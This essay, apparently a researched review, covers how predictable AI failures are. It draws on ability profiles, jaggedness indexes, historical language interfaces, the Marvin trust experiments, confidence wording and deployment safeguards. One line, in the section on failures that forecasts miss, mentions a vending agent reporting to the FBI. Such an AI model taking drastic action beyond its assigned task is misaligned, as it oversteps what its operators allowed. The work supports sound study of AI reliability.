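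The model's 18 abilities together form its *ability profile*. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. People blend such demands into a single sense of difficulty, so a model with an uneven profile may fail at a question that looks easier to them than one it has just answered.

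A model's measured ability is more useful to a forecaster than its average score, which depends on how hard the questions are. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 per cent of the relevant questions right. If the testers had added many more questions at the highest level of difficulty, its average would have fallen below 40 per cent, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3.

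GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, because paying people to do so would cost too much. Five people agreed on ratings for a sample of questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

Zhou and colleagues measured the forecasts by AUROC and *calibration error*. AUROC is the probability that a random question the model gets right has a higher forecast chance of success than a random question it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast chance of success and the actual success rate. The first three columns below give their results, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The last column is a rough calculation of what the scores mean for someone who wants to check the riskiest answers, assuming that the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow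 two bell curves of equal width.

| Questions to forecast | AUROC | Calibration error | Right answers a user must check to catch 90% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 45% |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 52% |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 | 63% |

These forecasts are far better than an average score, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it cannot distinguish one question from another. They also hold up better on new tasks than forecasts based on a question's wording. A language model that the team trained to predict success from the text matched the ratings on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84, but dropped to 0.79 on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a specialised chip for each model whose success it predicted, while the program that used the ratings trained in four seconds on a laptop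 processor.

A user would still have to check many good answers to catch most of the bad ones, especially on unfamiliar material. Zhou and colleagues blame the weaker results on new benchmarks on gaps in their questions. Many benchmarks make demands that the others do not, and there were too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models. They expect better coverage to make forecasts for new tasks as accurate as those for familiar ones, but have not tested this. Forecasts also lost accuracy on new benchmarks mainly for models built for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, for which AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Current leading models resemble these more than the older models whose failures were easier to forecast.

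*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Its results partly support the reply to Winograd and Flores, because many failures that look haphazard follow from demands that people can rate beforehand. But a user typing a question has neither the 18 ratings nor a program to combine them, so failures are as surprising to that user as before. Designers gain more from the method because they can rate thousands of questions before anyone uses the system.

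### From test questions to jobs

The method rates questions, but most jobs are not lists of questions. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted it for organisations deciding what work to give an AI system. Three of the five researchers had helped to develop the original scales. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failure matters more than high average performance, and that an organisation can use a weaker system more safely if it knows what makes that system fail. It can then assign people to check the risky work. If failures are unpredictable, it must either check everything or accept risks it cannot estimate.

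Their analogy is a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three. A success rate of 85 per cent across all attempts is little help in predicting the next jump, because it leaves out how high the bars were.

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities chosen for everyday work, such as remembering events, planning and understanding other people. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated test questions for each ability. The team dropped two abilities because the raters disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability often demanded several others. The team then estimated the profiles of six AI systems from the systems' results on 19,535 questions.

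The team also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to programming, to choose their five most important activities. For each activity, employees imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities. Employees were therefore describing their own work, which they know well, and didn't have to judge what AI can do, which changes with every release. Different workplace activities needed much the same core abilities, and the AI systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families.

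Prunty and colleagues score a system for an activity by taking a weighted geometric mean of its abilities, with the employees' points as weights. With two equally important abilities, the score is the square root of their product, so a system with abilities of 4 and 1 scores 2, the same as a system with abilities of 2 and 2. If the work requires at least 1.5 in both, only the second system can do it. The scores don't reflect this difference because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required.

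Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as comparative rather than as probabilities of success, and recommend using them to choose what to pilot, not to replace piloting. Their questions were also fairly easy. Only a small share reached level 4 on any of the eight groups and none reached level 5, so the profiles are least informative about the most demanding work.

### An index of jaggedness

A profile shows where a system is strong or weak, but it does not by itself show how unusual that pattern would be in a person. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring this against human scores. The researchers work at Google DeepMind. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

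z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. They limit z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The *jaggedness index* is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks:

J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, its index is 0. People are better at some tasks than others too, but the human averages reflect that, so a model with the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses also scores 0.

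Morris and colleagues give an example with two tests. They take the human average as 6.24 points (standard deviation 3.5) on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 64.2 per cent (standard deviation 22.8) on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
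| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better on both tests. It is also less uneven, because it improved most on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

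Morris and colleagues present the two tasks only to illustrate the arithmetic, and two tasks are too few to establish that Gemini became less jagged overall. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from strong students who sat the competition. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise the indexes to 2.01 and 1.26.

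More importantly for the 1986 claim, the index measures unevenness, not unpredictability. Anyone who had Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores could have given it mathematics and kept the visual puzzles for people. Users can plan for a known uneven profile, as they do with a pocket calculator, which is very good at arithmetic but can't do anything else. Agent B, which has a 70 per cent chance of success at every task, would have an index of 0 if people also did equally well at all of them, even though nobody can predict when it will fail.

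A low index can also hide unevenness within a task. A model may do well in a mathematics competition overall but fail at particular problems that look easy, and the index uses only the total score. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing measured jaggedness with the jaggedness users perceive, which may differ because of the interface, the user's skill or the tasks people bring. That comparison would come closer to measuring irregularity as Winograd and Flores meant it, but it would require user data that the worked example does not include.

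### Knowing the average but not the gaps

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from the user's lack of information. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), users know a system's average quality but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. The model places tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the rest from the nearest points on either side. Its uncertainty depends on where a task falls in the gap between them:

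uncertainty = (distance to left point × distance to right point) / length of gap

This is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2 (1 × 1 / 2) and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8 (4 × 4 / 8).

Gans compares the known points to pylons holding up a bridge. Suppose half of the bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, for an average of 5 metres. A person crossing the bridge spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If the walker considers an average of up to 6 metres safe, the 5-metre average makes the bridge look acceptable when it is not. In the full model, where the known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

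Adding pylons shortens the spans but does not even them out. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, which the walker would accept. The long spans still make up 80 per cent of the crossing. Gans uses this to explain how benchmark scores can rise while users continue to meet surprising failures. In his model, however, each failure becomes less severe as the gaps shrink, so the model does not show that better systems are harder to use.

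Gans also proves that, in the model, a user who knows the AI's uncertainty on each task always gains something on average from having access to it, even when relying on it for everything would be a mistake. Such a user can rely on the AI for tasks where its uncertainty is low and avoid using it where its uncertainty is high.

Real tasks do not lie along a line, and Gans chose these assumptions to keep the mathematics simple. The penalty from long gaps also depends on how testers calculate the average. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would reflect the long gaps correctly. Gaps in coverage also cannot be the only cause of unevenness, since Tsiokos changed the number of misreads by altering how a network received the totals, without changing the training data.

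A second working paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), focuses on the mismatch between benchmark tasks and an organisation's own tasks. Losses in deployment exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the organisation most often uses the system for the tasks it handles worst. Gans calls this a predictable effect of exposure, not noise. To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose a system makes errors in 2 per cent of summaries, 5 per cent of translations and 20 per cent of invoices, and all errors are equally serious.

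| | Summaries | Translations | Invoices | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 9.0% |
| Publisher | 70% | 20% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Accounting firm | 10% | 20% | 70% | 15.2% |

The accounting firm has more than three times the publisher's error rate with the same system. It could have forecast this by multiplying the system's error rate on each task by that task's share of the firm's work and adding up the results. Without that calculation, it may conclude that the system is erratic. Halving the errors on invoices would reduce the firm's overall error rate by 7 percentage points but the benchmark's by only 3.3, so the public score would understate the benefit to the firm. Gans therefore wants providers to report performance by category of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

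The forecast's accuracy depends on the categories. An accounting firm's invoices may be messier than those in the benchmark, and a single category can include very different problems. The problem about the small kiwis, for example, would count as ordinary school arithmetic.

### Failures that the forecasts miss

Designers can forecast that an answer will probably be wrong without knowing what the wrong answer will be or how much harm it will do. No rating of the vending task would have predicted a report to the FBI. Zhou and colleagues had the models answer text questions one at a time, and they note that their collection includes few tests of acting or adapting over time. Their results therefore provide little evidence about an agent whose later decisions depend on its earlier ones.

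The ratings also leave out changes that affect a model without changing what the task demands. Rewording an arithmetic problem, for example, should hardly change its ratings, but it can change whether a model gets the answer right. An invisible change to a photograph can also affect a model, but it would not change a person's rating of how hard the picture is to recognise. Forecasting these failures would require measuring how the model responds to small changes as well as what each task demands.

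Rare failures are also hard to forecast, because even on familiar tasks the calibration error was about one percentage point, which is larger than the difference between success rates of 99 and 99.9 per cent. An error of that size hardly matters to someone who checks every draft, but it does matter for unsupervised work where one mistake in a thousand is too many. Direct testing is slow too, since a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

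A profile also describes only one version of a model. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forecasting program on each model's own answers, so the program cannot forecast how an updated model will perform before anyone has tested it. Updates can introduce new failures, as one did in how Waymo's cars handled school buses. But the ratings describe the questions, so they remain valid when the model changes. A developer can therefore make a new profile by running the updated model on the same questions before releasing it.

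## Helping users learn a system's limits

A developer can rate thousands of questions before releasing a system, but users have to work out its limits from what they see. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they began writing programs that accepted typed questions in a small part of English.

### Staying within a fragment of English

William Watt worked on such programs at the US National Bureau of Standards. Watt's *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (1965) starts with a user whose question "Is a neuron here?" has just succeeded. The user will naturally try similar sentences next, such as "Are there any neurons here?" or "Is an astrocyte here?" If the program's grammar happens to leave one of them out, the user can't tell that from the sentence itself.

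Watt compared the user to an American archaeologist talking to a French colleague who knows a little English. The American begins with simple sentences and makes them more complicated until the Frenchman can't follow. The Frenchman goes beyond the vocabulary and grammar they share less often, because English is foreign to him and he notices when he is making up a new expression. For the same reason, Watt thought people would find it easier to stay within the programming language ALGOL than within a fragment of their own language.

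This is an early argument that imitation itself causes the trouble, because people who can use some English with a system are tempted to use the rest of it. Watt found the idea highly plausible but knew of no experiment that had tested it.

In *Habitability*, Watt (1968) called a language *habitable* if its users can express themselves without straying into sentences it does not allow. He proposed finding out which sentences people were likely to try next and adding those to the grammar. But he thought that a grammar covering every English sentence appropriate to a subject would be impossibly large, so designers would have to leave many out without making the language uninhabitable.

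Users of PLANES, a program that answered typed questions about a database, badly misjudged its limits. *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (Thompson, Ross and colleagues, 1983) describes Harry Tennant's 1980 evaluation of the program. PLANES failed on a third of even simple questions, so users concluded that it would not understand harder ones and stopped asking them, although it could have answered many. They failed to solve many of their assigned problems, even though Tennant had designed these to match fairly straightforward questions that PLANES could handle.

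Users also could not tell why a question had failed. Sometimes PLANES had the data but did not recognise the wording. At other times it lacked the data, and users kept rewording a question it could never answer. A training session on the program's abilities and limits did not prevent this, and users did not adapt with use.

These failures in PLANES were visible, with no fluent wrong answers to mask them, yet users still misjudged what the system could do. Visible failures are therefore not enough to teach people a system's limits. The users also trusted PLANES too little, which is the opposite of overtrusting a language model. When failures are irregular, people may avoid a system where it works as well as rely on it where it doesn't.

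Developers usually collected the questions that had failed and extended the program to cover them. Thompson and colleagues point out that this can make the program's limits harder to learn, because the program then accepts one question and rejects a similar one that nobody had asked.

### Menus in place of typing

Hayes (1980), in *Expanding the Horizons of Natural Language Interfaces*, made a very similar claim about conversation six years before Winograd and Flores published theirs. Human conversation depends on more knowledge than programs of the time could use. Hayes predicted that partial success in imitating it would raise false expectations, and that users would be frustrated when the program failed to meet them.

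He still wanted programs to do what people do in conversation, such as correct misunderstandings and keep track of the subject, but in ways that suited a computer with a graphics screen and a pointing device. If a user typed "Smith" and the database held twenty Smiths, the computer could list them all and let the user point to one, whereas a person would have to ask which Smith the user meant. If the computer guessed at a misspelt word, it could change the word on the screen and highlight the change, so the user could see how it had interpreted the request.

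Hayes wanted to keep typed English, which is useful for describing things that are not on the screen. But he thought that interfaces in which the user and the computer take turns typing were "doomed". He was wrong about that, since today's chatbots work this way, but his warning about false expectations does not depend on that prediction.

*Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (Tennant, Ross and colleagues, 1983) describes NLMenu, a Texas Instruments program that went further and removed typing almost entirely. The user built a question by choosing words and phrases from menus with a mouse. After each choice, the program worked out which words its grammar allowed next and activated only those. For example, a user could ask for red or blue parts whose suppliers had a status above 10. The inactive menus stayed on the screen so that users could see what else they might ask, and users could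 erase a choice that turned out to be unhelpful.

Tennant and colleagues claimed a failure rate of zero for NLMenu because users could not enter a sentence that the program was unable to interpret. That rate does not count cases where a user chose a question other than the one they meant to ask, which was still possible. When a sentence had two readings, the program displayed both and let the user pick.

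In pilot studies, experienced computer users and beginners solved all the problems that Tennant and colleagues gave them. This is a striking result compared with PLANES, but the researchers do not say how many people took part or how long they needed. The comparison is also loose, because they were testing their own program on a different database from PLANES's, and each study covered a single interface.

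The menus allowed only one phrasing for each question. Participants said the wording was stilted at times but that this did not bother them. The menus also became hard to search when a database had more than about ten tables, or tables with more than about twenty columns. This approach can show users all of a system's limits only when the whole set of possible requests is small enough to display.

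*Human Engineering For Applied Natural Language Processing* (Hendrix, 1977) describes a less restrictive approach. Users of Hendrix's program, LIFER, could ask in English what language it accepted and could add their own synonyms and paraphrases. If a question about who "commands" a ship failed, the user could tell LIFER to treat it as a question about the ship's captain. But this works only if the user already knows a wording that the program accepts.

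Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986), in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, argued that menus could not work for programs that gave advice. If a program tells a house buyer to insist on an "engineering inspection clause", the buyer may need to ask what that is, whether they have understood it and why it matters. People often arrive without a well-formed problem or an accurate idea of what the program can do. Finin and colleagues quoted Suchman's view that communication succeeds because people repair trouble, not because trouble is absent, and concluded that advisory programs need rich conversation.

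The disagreement partly reflects the different tasks. A stock database has a fixed set of columns, but nobody can list in advance every question a house buyer might have. Language models offer the conversation that Finin and colleagues wanted and can interpret almost any wording. Users therefore now have to learn which answers are right, rather than which questions the system accepts, and menus don't show them this.

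### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn such a boundary. In their game, the player decides whether each object on an assembly line is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin makes a recommendation, and the player can either accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. The player learns the result after every choice.

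The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. With these payments, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16.

Marvin's mistakes followed a rule based on features such as colour, shape and size. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary *parsimonious* if it is simple to state, such as "wrong on small circles". A boundary is *stochastic* if the rule separates right from wrong answers imperfectly, for example if Marvin is wrong on only 85 per cent of small circles.

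To see why simplicity matters, suppose objects are small or large, red or blue, and square or circular, with all eight combinations equally common. One adviser is wrong on small circles, and another is wrong on small red squares and large blue circles. Each is wrong on two of the eight combinations, so both are 75 per cent accurate. The table shows what a player would earn on average over 100 objects.

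| Player's strategy | Wrong on small circles | Wrong on small red squares and large blue circles |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Compute everything | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Compute small objects, accept the rest | $2.00 | −$0.50 |
| Compute exactly the objects it gets wrong | $3.00 | $3.00 |

A player who knows the boundary exactly earns the same whether it is simple or complicated. When it is simple, a player who has noticed only that the adviser makes mistakes on small objects still makes money. When it is complicated, no rule based on a single feature identifies more than half of the errors, so a player with a roughly right idea of the boundary earns less than one who never trusts the adviser.

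Knowing the adviser's average accuracy does not help here. A player who knows only that the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time should compute everything, because that is below the 80 per cent threshold. The player would then earn nothing from an adviser that could have been worth $3.

### What the players learned

Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. On average, players came closer to the best possible strategy as they played.

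They describe one player's progress when Marvin was wrong on small circles. She first lost money on a small red circle and learned to compute those. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles, and after she had learned to compute them too, she made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to combine these lessons and compute all small circles. Her earlier idea of when Marvin was wrong was too narrow, but players could also form one that was too broad, by distrusting all small objects.

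Teams did worse when Marvin's errors followed two separate patterns ("red squares, or small circles") instead of one. They also generally did worse when objects had more visible features, since players had more possible patterns to consider. But when the errors followed a single pattern, teams did better if that pattern included more features, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

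Players learned Marvin's limits much less well when its errors were more random. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern and usually wrong inside it, the share of players who made the best choice rose towards 100 per cent. When it was wrong on 85 per cent of objects inside the pattern and 15 per cent of those outside, the share stayed near 50 per cent, so players learned almost nothing from practice with immediate feedback.

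The payments may explain part of that null result. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice was worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when that advice was always right. Players therefore had much less to gain from learning the boundary and could protect themselves at little cost by computing everything. A version that paid the same for learning either boundary would show how much of the difficulty came from the randomness.

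Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players in each version, leaving about 19 of the 25, to exclude people who were not trying. This will also have removed some people who tried but could not learn the boundary, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

Learning a system's limits is also easier in the game than in most real work. Players saw a few clearly defined features and found out at once whether Marvin had been right. A doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has to wait for the answer, and may never learn whether a patient who got extra care would have returned without it.

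Even a regular boundary can seem random to someone who cannot see the features that define it. Bansal and colleagues give this as one reason why real boundaries are stochastic. If Marvin's errors depended on an object's weight, which the player could not see, Marvin could be right about one object and wrong about another that looked the same. Image classifiers that rely on patterns invisible to people create the same problem, and practice would not help users see those patterns.

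Researchers have done little to follow up these comparisons, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), which returned to the question seven years later.

### Updates that undo what people have learned

An update that makes a system more accurate can still leave its users worse off. Bansal and several of the same colleagues showed this in an earlier experiment, which *Beyond Accuracy* summarises. After people had learned when to trust an adviser, it was replaced by a more accurate version that made mistakes in cases they had stopped checking.

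For example, suppose a player has learned to compute small circles, and an update raises the adviser's accuracy from 75 to 87.5 per cent. The adviser is now wrong on only one of the eight kinds of object, and the player's earnings depend on which one.

| Version | Accuracy | Earnings with the old habit | Earnings once the player learns the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, wrong on small circles | 75% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
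| Update wrong on small red circles | 87.5% | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Update wrong on large red squares | 87.5% | $0.50 | $3.50 |

If the adviser's remaining errors are among its old ones, the player loses nothing and can gain a little by learning the new boundary. If the errors occur somewhere new, the player's earnings fall by five sixths until the player discovers the change, even though the adviser makes half as many mistakes.

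The researchers measure an update's *backward compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. It is 100 per cent for the update that fails on small red circles and 83 per cent for the one that fails on large red squares. Developers can improve it by penalising new errors during training, though they may have to give up some accuracy. They can measure it just by running both versions on the same cases, even if they can't describe either boundary.

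Waymo's school-bus failures had this form, and a new version of a language model can likewise leave its users checking the wrong answers.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

A language model could make its limits easier to learn by indicating which of its answers are doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well models do this now and whether different wording would help.

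They first measured each model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". Ordinary users see only an answer and an explanation, not these numbers.

The researchers then showed 301 people questions with the model's explanations and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from subjects where people without training do little better than chance, so most participants had to judge by the explanation.

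When people saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was, so that confidence contained useful information about reliability that the models' wording did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

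The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so they included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of its questions right, Google's PaLM 2 got 50 per cent, and a small version of GPT-4o got 63 per cent on trivia. A participant who knew roughly how accurate the model usually was, but expected a normal mixture of questions, would have guessed too high.

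A second experiment used explanations of three lengths, each beginning with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is good evidence that wording can help, with two reservations. Participants judged single answers rather than working with a model for weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether people would start to ignore the warnings. Wording also cannot reveal errors the model is confident about. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has low confidence in 30 of those answers. Wording that reflects its confidence would warn the user about the 30 but make the other 10 look safer than before.

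The warnings are also only as reliable as the confidence estimates behind them. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to state their confidence, but Steyvers and colleagues note that this method has proved less accurate than reading a model's internal probabilities.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tests how well a model's verbal expressions of confidence distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and counts "I don't know" as one such expression. An explicit "I don't know" at the right moment would give users a signal that PLANES never gave them.

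### Microsoft's guidelines

In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a list of 18 recommendations for designers. They had 49 design practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 common products. This tested whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether following them helps users predict a product's failures. Three of the researchers behind the Marvin experiments also worked on the guidelines, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

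The first item on the list is to make clear what a system can do. NLMenu showed users everything it could do, and they solved their problems. An explanation beforehand seems to be a poor substitute, since PLANES users had received one and still misjudged the program. A designer cannot display everything a general chatbot can do, and people would extrapolate from a few sample questions, as Watt expected.

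The next guideline is to make clear how well the system performs. An overall success rate is not enough, as the Marvin example shows. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers instead test a system on different groups of cases and tell users how it performs on each. An ability profile could supply some of this information, though broad groups can still hide odd failures.

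Another guideline is to explain why the system did what it did. This calls for caution, because participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study overestimated the accuracy of answers despite seeing explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues point out that some explanations describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and that checking an explanation may take as long as doing the task.

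Amershi and colleagues also recommend that a system ask for clarification or do less when it is uncertain about the user's goal. NLMenu did this by displaying two readings of an ambiguous question. Extending this advice to doubtful answers fits the evidence on worded confidence, but a system can follow it only when it detects its own uncertainty. The guideline would not have stopped MYCIN's advice on cholera, because the program did not detect that anything was missing.

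The guidelines on updates have the clearest experimental support. They recommend limiting disruptive changes and telling users when a system changes or gains abilities. The update experiment shows why disruption matters, and a developer can measure compatibility without understanding the boundary. Telling users about a change is harder. A notice that a model has improved may encourage people to check less just as its errors start appearing in different places. To warn users where to check, the developer would first have to find the new errors.

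## What designers can do before release

Besides telling users about a system's limits, designers can choose before release how much of a human ability to imitate. Winograd and Flores wanted tools that leave understanding to people. Some cognitive scientists now propose systems that imitate human thinking more fully, so that they fail in ways people recognise. Designers can also keep the partial imitation but limit where it operates and prepare for failures.

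### The Coordinator

Winograd and Flores's own approach produced The Coordinator, a commercial program for office messages. Winograd (1987) explains how it worked in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. To ask a colleague for something, a user chose "Request" from a menu, typed the message in ordinary English and could add dates for the reply and the finished work. The colleague's menu then offered only moves that made sense at that point, such as promising, declining or making a counter-offer. After promising, the colleague could no longer decline, but could cancel or report that the work was done. The program could use these choices to list every conversation in which somebody was waiting for the user to act.

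The program never interpreted the messages. A request could be the single word "Noon?" if the two people often had lunch together. Winograd's rule was that people should interpret the language, while the program handled only what they had explicitly declared.

O'Malley objected in *Book Reviews* that the Coordinator broke its designers' own principles. According to their book, people notice the structure of a conversation only when something goes wrong. The Coordinator made users notice it all the time by asking whether each message was a request, an offer or a promise. She thought this exposed it to the criticisms Winograd and Flores had made of interfaces that process ordinary language.

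In partial defence of the program, Winograd wrote that users did not experience the menus as extra work, because choosing an item replaced some of the typing. A surprising number of replies needed only the program's ready-made text, such as "I promise to do as you request". More importantly for the 1986 claim, a program that does not interpret messages gives users little reason to think it has understood them. Its questions may be annoying, but they come at predictable points and users can see why. O'Malley was right that the program interrupted people, but it did not do so in the irregular and incomprehensible way that Winograd and Flores had warned about.

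The program's success also depended on whether people wanted to use it. Pacific Bell, an American telephone company, tried it with 15 employees in different jobs and places. *Computer Support* (1990) reports no major difficulties, but considerable dislike of the structured language. After a four-hour course, each user needed at least two more hours of individual training. *A case study of CSCW in a dispersed organization* (1988) adds that the group was not convinced the program was worth the effort of learning it. The trial was also meant to test the theory of language behind the program but failed to do so, so it is stronger evidence against this product than against tools that avoid imitation.

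Suchman (1993) raised a different problem in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, arguing that making employees label their intentions was a way of controlling them. Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, compared the labels to bookkeeping. His grandfather had kept the money for his small business in his pocket, but needed systematic records once the business grew. Winograd conceded that The Coordinator could create some breakdowns while preventing others. It and its successors had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large factory division than for a group of telecommunications researchers, whose work had less structure to begin with.

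A designer could apply the same approach to a language model by having it find the relevant paragraph of a company's refund policy and display it word for word. Customers would have to interpret the policy themselves instead of getting a direct answer, and the model could still pick the wrong paragraph, but it could not invent a policy.

### Making failures more human

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI systems are jagged because their training data record what people do but very little of the thinking behind it. The missing part, which the paper calls *cognitive dark matter*, includes *metacognition* (monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes badly), common sense and the ability to switch strategies.

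Their main example is a request for a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could write the code for a board with draggable pieces, but often filled it with invalid positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the dragging but would check that the puzzles worked. The researchers also repeatedly gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, feedback on its mistakes, but could not get it to try another strategy. They call such failures "alien" and want systems that "fail better", in ways people can understand, anticipate and correct.

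They propose training models on three kinds of data about human thinking:

- estimates of what people were thinking, calculated by fitting psychological models to their behaviour
- records of people at work, such as their eye movements or their descriptions of each step as they take it
- brain activity recorded while people perform a task

Some evidence supports parts of this plan. Mineault and colleagues cite studies in which rewarding correct intermediate steps improved models' mathematics, and others in which training on brain data made networks harder to fool with adversarial images. Neither result shows that the remaining failures became easier for users to understand.

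They also compare how people and models cope with longer tasks. Their curve can be written as

success rate = 0.5^((t / t₅₀)^k)

where *t* is the length of a task and *t₅₀* is the length at which the success rate is 50 per cent. If every hour of work carries the same risk of failure, *k* is 1. A lower *k* means that the risk falls as the work goes on. Mineault and colleagues estimate *k* at about 0.68 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for people. The table gives the success rates that follow.

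| | Task a tenth as long as t₅₀ | Task of length t₅₀ | Task ten times as long as t₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every hour | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 87% | 50% | 4% |
| People | 74% | 50% | 20% |

People do much better than AI agents on tasks far longer than those each completes half the time. Mineault and colleagues attribute this partly to metacognition, which lets people recover from mistakes. This fits the behavior of the vending agents, which rarely went back to check whether a delivery had arrived. But people also fail more often than agents on relatively short tasks, so a task's length predicts people's failures less well. The comparison supports the claim that people recover better, but not that their failures are easier to predict.

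Most of the proposal is untested. Nobody knows how much brain data such training would need, so Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting about 500 hours first to see whether the approach works. Even if such training made models more capable, it might not make their failures more understandable. Researchers could test this by showing people some failures of an ordinary model and of one trained on human thinking, then asking them to predict further failures of each. Fuller imitation could also backfire, because users may expect more of a system that resembles a person more closely.

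The chess example also suggests a simpler remedy. The app already imported a chess library that could check whether a position was valid. A designer could stop the invalid puzzles by requiring every puzzle to pass that check, without having to make the model imitate a chess player's reasoning.

### Limits, detection and fallback

The compulsory check belongs to the third approach, in which designers restrict the system to certain tasks or conditions, as an operational design domain does for a car. They also add a way to detect when the system has gone outside those limits or produced a doubtful result, and decide what should happen then.

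An online shop might, for example, build a customer-service assistant on a language model. The shop could limit the assistant to questions about orders, deliveries and returns, have a second program check each message and answer, and pass anything doubtful to an employee.

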